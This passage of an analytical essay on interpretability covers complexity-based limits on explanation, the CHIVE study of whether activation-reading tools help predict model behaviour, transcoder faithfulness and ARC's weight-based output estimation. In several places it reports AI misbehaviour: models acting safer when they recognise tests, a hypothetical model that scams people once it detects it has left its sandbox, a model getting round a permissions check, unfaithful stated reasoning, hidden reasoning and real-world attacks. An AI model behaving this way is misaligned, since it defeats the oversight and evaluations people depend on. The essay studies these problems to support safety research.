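*Glass box learners want to be black box* also cites a theorem by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg proved that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain Kolmogorov complexity must itself have about that complexity.

The proof is another diagonal argument. For any program P that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, we can generate a sequence that P always gets wrong by running P at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program that generates this sequence consists of P and a few extra lines, so the sequence is barely more complex than P. So no short program can learn all the patterns that take a long program to generate.

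The theorem rules out a simple program that can learn everything, but it supports the dilemma less than it seems to. The sequence on which P fails was constructed to make it fail, and ordinary text contains nothing like it. A short learning program could do very well on all the sequences people care about. The theorem also concerns the program before it learns, whereas the dilemma is about what the program contains afterwards.

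A counting argument is more relevant. Suppose a system can answer a million yes-or-no questions, and knowing some of the answers doesn't help predict the others. There are 2^1,000,000 possible lists of answers, but fewer than 2^999,990 descriptions shorter than 999,990 bits. So for more than 99.9% of the lists, any system that gives those answers needs a description at least 999,990 bits long. Real facts are partly predictable from one another, which shortens the description needed, but it must still include whatever can't be predicted, however clever the algorithm.

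### Is there a description shorter than the weights?

AlphaZero has a description much shorter than its weights. Its network has more than 20 million weights, but its training data came entirely from games against itself. If engineers ran the training in a fixed order and generated the random choices from a known starting number, then the training program, the rules of chess and that number would determine every weight. Anyone with enough computing power could recreate the network from a fairly short file. As with the simulated organisms that evolve in a tournament, they could do this without knowing how the result works.

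A language model has a similar recipe, but the recipe must include the training text, which is usually longer than the weights. Engineers can often shorten the weights by rounding each from 16 bits to 4 with little loss of performance, but this doesn't make them easier to read. Nobody knows whether a large language model has a far shorter equivalent, and no general method can prove that none exists.

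Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, presents what he calls the Complexity Gap Theorem. Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a model f, and let g be an explanation of it. If

K(g) < K(f) − c

for a certain constant c, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. The proof takes two lines. If g always gave the same output as f, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g).

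The theorem is correct but follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. We also learn less about neural networks from it than its name suggests, because Rao treats a model as the function from inputs to outputs, regardless of its weights. Under this definition, the addition network has a tiny K(f), because one line of code gives the same answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular network lacks a short explanation.

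The theorem also does not limit how good a short explanation can be on average. An explanation that fails on one input in a trillion is consistent with it. Rao concludes that no regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error, but this theorem rules out only zero error.

Rao also makes a stronger claim about functions that give a random yes or no for every string of n bits. His counting argument shows that, almost certainly, any explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table of 2^n answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. He claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which can't be right. For n = 20, the table has 1,048,576 answers. An explanation could list all but the last thousand and give "no" for those, which would make it wrong on less than 0.1% of the inputs. Trained networks,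 however, aren't random functions, and they succeed on new inputs because they have picked up regularities.

Rao's "explanation" can be any function with roughly the right outputs, whatever procedure produces them, so the Clock and the Pizza would count as the same explanation. In the terms used here, his theorem limits descriptions of what a model does.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

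Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction for a bolder claim than Rao's. Suppose human-readable rules could completely describe a language model's behaviour. They would then be equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human specialists. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists and that the valuable abilities are exactly those that rules can't capture.

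The argument changes the meaning of "expert system" halfway through. The rules people wrote by interviewing experts were weaker than language models, but that doesn't mean every readable set of rules must be. Researchers could find better rules by studying a trained model, as they did for the addition network.

The conclusion also goes beyond the premises. If no set of readable rules covered everything a model can do, some of its abilities would be unexplainable, but not necessarily all the valuable ones. Chess offers evidence for a more modest claim, that people had not managed to write down everything that makes a position good. The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero evaluated positions using features people had chosen by hand, and it didn't win a game even though it examined nearly 900 times as many positions per second. Schut and colleagues could still teach grandmasters part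 of what AlphaZero had learned.

Cheng argues that a network can't be reduced to rules even in principle, because its variables all affect one another continuously, while rules are discrete. But a digital computer runs the network using numbers with finitely many digits, so a finite list of discrete steps reproduces it exactly. The obstacle is that the list is far too long for anyone to follow. Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as evidence that a language model can't fully explain itself. That theorem concerns which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't prevent a program from describing itself, and programmers have written many programs that print their own source code.

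The Q-gap would narrow if a large model's exact behaviour had no short description. Its learned algorithm would then have no short description either, because running the algorithm reproduces the behaviour. Saying exactly what the model does and saying how it works would both take an enormous number of words. The model would be like the visual brain, which von Neumann thought might be its own simplest description.

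The reverse doesn't hold, since a complicated mechanism can have simple behaviour, as the addition network does. Even if the descriptions of mechanism and behaviour are equally long, finding AlphaZero's next move still takes the computation done in the search.

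## Does finding a model's internal mechanisms help to predict its behaviour?

Nobody has recovered the whole learned algorithm of a large language model, so researchers can't yet test whether having it would help them predict what the model does. In a large comparison from August 2026, the partial information they can now get from inside a network didn't help. In a much simpler setting, however, a method that works from a network's weights predicts its average output with less computation than running the network.

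### Is it better to run the model?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a LessWrong essay from late 2022, assumes that an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings will plausibly be computationally irreducible. If so, the essay argues, the most efficient way to find out what the system will do in some environment is to run it in exactly that environment, and studying its internal data would be no faster.

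The essay compares such systems to ecology, where scientists can often explain a chain of events afterwards but could not have forecast it. Robust predictions in biology tend to come from simple models that ignore most of the detail. Fisher's principle, for example, explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters. If daughters were scarce, parents who had more of them would have more grandchildren, so daughters would become more common. The argument needs no knowledge of the genes involved, but it predicts only one trait. The essay therefore recommends safety plans based on equally simple models, such as limiting which actions an AI can take.

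The irreducibility argument has an uncertain premise, since nobody has proved even Rule 30 irreducible. But the most useful replies accepted the premise and questioned what follows from it. A commenter, Erik, argued that fine detail can support a coarse prediction. In Erik's example, researchers find a computation that checks whether the model is still in a training sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). When they change the result of the check, the model starts trying to scam simulated people out of money. Ordinary tests would miss this because the check would give its usual result. Erik thought the example unrealistically optimistic, but saw no reason why irreducibility would rule it out.

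Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* opens with a similar case from 2025. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to this recognition, and when they suppressed them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its ordinary test results had probably made it look slightly safer than it was, although tampering with a network's activity can itself cause odd behaviour.

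The essay's author replied to critics that nobody knows the environment in which an AI will eventually operate. A finding about its internals might hold in every environment researchers have tried and fail in a new one, such as a world where somebody has broken RSA encryption. The warning is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to predicting behaviour by running the model, because nobody can run it in an environment that doesn't exist yet.

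Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument would also apply to people, who are complicated but whom we predict quite well from their goals, habits and knowledge. The author agreed, and said the main point was that it is hard to find out someone's intentions by examining their brain. That leaves a narrower disagreement about how soon researchers could reliably read such things from a network.

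The essay treats the Human Brain Project as a warning. The project, with a planned budget of $1.6 billion, tried to simulate the brain from the bottom up, and hundreds of neuroscientists boycotted it as a waste of money. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, replied that neural networks are far easier to study than brains because researchers can read every weight and every unit's activity exactly, repeat an experiment on identical copies, and look up what the network was trained on.

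### Explaining surprises by editing the prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a network's activity helps in practice. They judged an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Their system for producing such explanations is CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

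In one of its cases, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's reply gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 replies misstated the range. The error appeared in only one of 30 replies when CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b, and in about 57% of replies when the names were "upper" and "lower". Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference. Gemma had apparently relied on the usual meanings of the names, even though it traced the arithmetic correctly.

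CHIVE finds and investigates such cases in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
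3. Opus runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour has changed.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and only investigations with at least 8 points out of 10 go forward.

An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90. Karvonen and colleagues relied only on the measured results, because a language model wrote the explanations and they might be wrong. They turned the results into claims that a certain edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and left out anything in between. The false claims were plausible because Opus had picked those edits as promising.

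They also removed claims that had vague causes, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results that didn't repeat. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### Three tools that didn't help

The next step was to see how well another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could tell the true claims from the false ones. It read the original conversation and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. Each tool reads Gemma's activations, the numbers that the network produces inside itself as it processes a text:

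- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary words.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors:

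| Predictor | Conversation only | Plus activation oracle | Plus natural-language autoencoder | Plus sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same when the researchers studied a different model, Qwen3-8B, and when they allowed more or fewer consultations. They also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to look for better ways of using the tools, but it found none.

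The tools changed the predictor's answers. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and those that can't. Opus correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change the recommendation.

But the same tool also misled Opus. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated function, and Gemma stopped using it when CHIVE changed that default. The autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that the default didn't matter. Opus had predicted correctly when it saw only the conversation.

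The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a reader could already see both in the conversation. The outputs lacked the connection between the two. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated that the edited part caused the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 true claims the researchers examined.

People often defend such tools as a source of hypotheses. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of some odd behaviour. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, each model included the cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

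The study is strong evidence about these tools but much weaker evidence about mechanisms. All three describe what a network represents at some point in its calculation, but none recovers the procedure that takes it from one point to the next. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that causal claims may require access to the weights or to whole circuits. They also didn't let the predictor alter Gemma's activity, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on altering the model's activity in this way.

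The same kinds of tools had also helped in earlier auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide something and an auditor tries to find it. If the model is hiding a secret word, the word may show up in its activations but nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out. The cause of Gemma's natural mistakes was usually visible, but so were many other possible causes.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discussed what it means for Anthropic's safety reports. One report stated that a model viewed getting round a permissions check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have got round the check if it had not seen this as legitimate, and that situation was not observed. Karvonen and colleagues think that causal claims based on the tools' outputs should count only as suggestive, and that researchers should ideally test them by experiment. They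 still value the tools because no other method gives evidence about a model's internal states.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and attributed this in its reasoning to the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

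### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no to tens of thousands of claims about its own behaviour. They did the same with a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, which had also carried out its own investigations. On new investigations, both models then predicted about as well as Opus 4.8.

The training also helped with a task it didn't include. The model is given a prompt containing a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and is asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time. The researchers tested it on online posts that ask whether the writer behaved badly, with the user's opinion added as a hint. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the hint had changed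 its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't.

A model might get better at this by learning to consult its own internal state. To check, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. So the models probably learned facts about behaviour that any outsider could learn from the same data. This fits Dijkstra's version of the Q-gap, although these models, like other trained predictors, don't provide a description that a person could read.

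Training the models to explain their behaviour in words worked less well. Their explanations helped weak models to predict the results of edits but misled strong models, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

### A copy that works differently

An explanation can also mislead if it describes a different mechanism from the one in the network. Researchers often make a layer of a network easier to study by training a replacement, called a transcoder, which learns to produce the layer's output from the layer's input using as few active features as possible. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) asks whether the transcoder produces that output in the same way as the layer, and calls it mechanistically unfaithful if it doesn't.

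Olah's example is a layer that receives a list of numbers and removes their minus signs. It can do this with two units for each number x:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A transcoder trained on varied lists learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer at once, although the layer itself processes the list like any other. Training rewarded the transcoder for using few features, and the extra feature let it use one for this list instead of three.

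The extra feature adds the same amount to each of the first three outputs:

max(0, λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On the repeated list, the amount is 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct. On the list (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, …), it is 6 − 2 = 4. If no other feature responds, the transcoder's first three outputs are 4, while the real layer's are 2. A researcher who checked the transcoder only on its training data would miss this error. A prediction from the mechanism would be most valuable on unfamiliar inputs like this one, because there are no test results for them.

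Olah suggests comparing how the real layer and the extra feature respond to small changes. If the first number in the repeated list rises slightly, the real layer changes only its first output, but the extra feature changes three. When Olah penalised such differences during training, the extra feature disappeared, though a few of the other features remained slightly off.

The note is explicitly preliminary. Its example has one layer, and Olah points out that each unit in a real network helps represent several things, so an exact match might not be desirable. Replacing one layer at a time also limits how far the mechanisms can diverge. Researchers have other checks, such as removing parts of the computation, as Nanda and colleagues did with the addition network.

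### Predicting an average from the weights

The best evidence that a model's internals can help predict its behaviour comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies how to make AI systems safe. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) over random inputs. An MLP is a simple kind of network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

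The usual method is to run the network on N random inputs and average the outputs. If a single output has variance V, the expected squared error of this estimate is V/N, so reducing the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs.

Wu and colleagues don't run any inputs. They start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. The first layer is easy. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), a weighted sum of them is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation

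σ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The unit then replaces negative sums with zero, so its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. For a unit with two inputs and weights 3 and 4, σ is 5, so the average is just under 2.

In later layers, the incoming numbers are no longer exactly normal or independent, so the method tracks quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which describe how pairs of units vary together. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The weighted sums are straightforward to handle, but the method must approximate the step that removes negative values, using the first few terms of an infinite series.

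If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, the best version of the method needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², so doubling the network's width doubles the method's speed advantage.

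The proof assumes that the weights are random and independent, the inputs are normal, and each unit applies a polynomial to its weighted sum. Standard units that replace negative values with zero don't meet the last condition, but the method worked with them in experiments. In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers (those between input and output), the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was about 10 to 100. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, and the current software is less efficient in running time.

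The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, which sampling tends to miss. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit's weighted sum would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. For events rarer than about one in 5,695, sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing that the event never happens. The method's typical error was below 30% even for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs.

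These results show that running a network isn't always the most efficient way to predict its average output or how often some event occurs. They don't provide a shortcut to the output for a particular input. The networks also have random weights and haven't learned any algorithm, so "how it works" here means only the weights.

The method is still far from working on large models. The network with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights, while a large language model has billions. More importantly, the method relies, much as the gas law does, on each sum combining many small, nearly independent contributions, and training makes the weights depend on one another in ways that random choice would not. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.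 For a language model, they would also need a mathematical description of the text users will send it.

ARC hopes to close this gap by recording each piece of structure as it appears in a network's weights during training and using it to correct the estimate. Eventually, researchers would estimate the chance that the model does something catastrophic. This part of the plan is at an early stage, and one of ARC's researchers admits in an overview that they don't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

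ARC wants to watch the training because the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except its outputs. If someone disguised a network in this way, studying its weights would be no better than testing it from outside. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a disguise, but ARC wants a method that would work even on a deceptive model.

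Researchers at ARC also conjecture that a method based on a network's internals can always predict its behaviour at least as well as any other method, provided it has the history of the weights. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. That would remove the advantage of Elo ratings, at least in principle. So far, the evidence comes mostly from simple, random systems.

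### Is it worth looking for mechanisms?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability deserves fewer resources. An advanced model has terabytes of weights, and a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph of explanation. An explanation that short must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a good argument against expecting an explanation to be both short and complete. It has less force against partial explanations, because someone who finds that a model checks for a sandbox has learned something important without understanding the rest of the model. Short summaries of test results also leave out unusual cases.

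The article's other argument is based on the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds when researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled a certain task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In the BERT and Chinchilla cases, the explanation fitted the data researchers had used to find it but did not fully hold for slightly different data.

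The article recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which its author has helped to develop. But the natural-language autoencoder and the activation oracle also describe activity as a whole instead of tracing circuits, and they gave no advantage in CHIVE. So a higher-level description isn't enough to make prediction easier. Representation engineers also alter the activity they find, which CHIVE didn't allow.

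Defenders can point to some progress in 2026. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May reports that a feature's connections to later parts of a network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. This is a prediction from internals, but it concerns the effects of deliberate tampering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October describes a better way to read the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning.

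testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, discusses claims by the company Goodfire that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. In one kind of language model, Goodfire could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations and raise the loss by only 2.9%. It also reported that automatically written explanations of neurons predict when they will fire. That is a useful test of the explanations, but a person who can predict one neuron's firing may still be unable to predict what the model will write.

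Two of the field's leading teams have changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. Nanda had earlier led the work on the addition network, one of the clearest successes of reverse-engineering.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts, but that this had proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

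One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. A monitor can be useful without predicting far ahead. If it detects that a model is concealing something, someone can intervene even without knowing why the model is doing so.

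Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, such as attacks on real computer systems. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on working out which parts of the situation drove the model's decisions. That is close to the question in CHIVE, where reading activations added nothing to reading the conversation. This behaviour is more sophisticated than Gemma's coding mistakes, and the tools may be better suited to it. But an investigator who wants to know whether part of the situation caused an attack still has good reason to change that part and run the model again.
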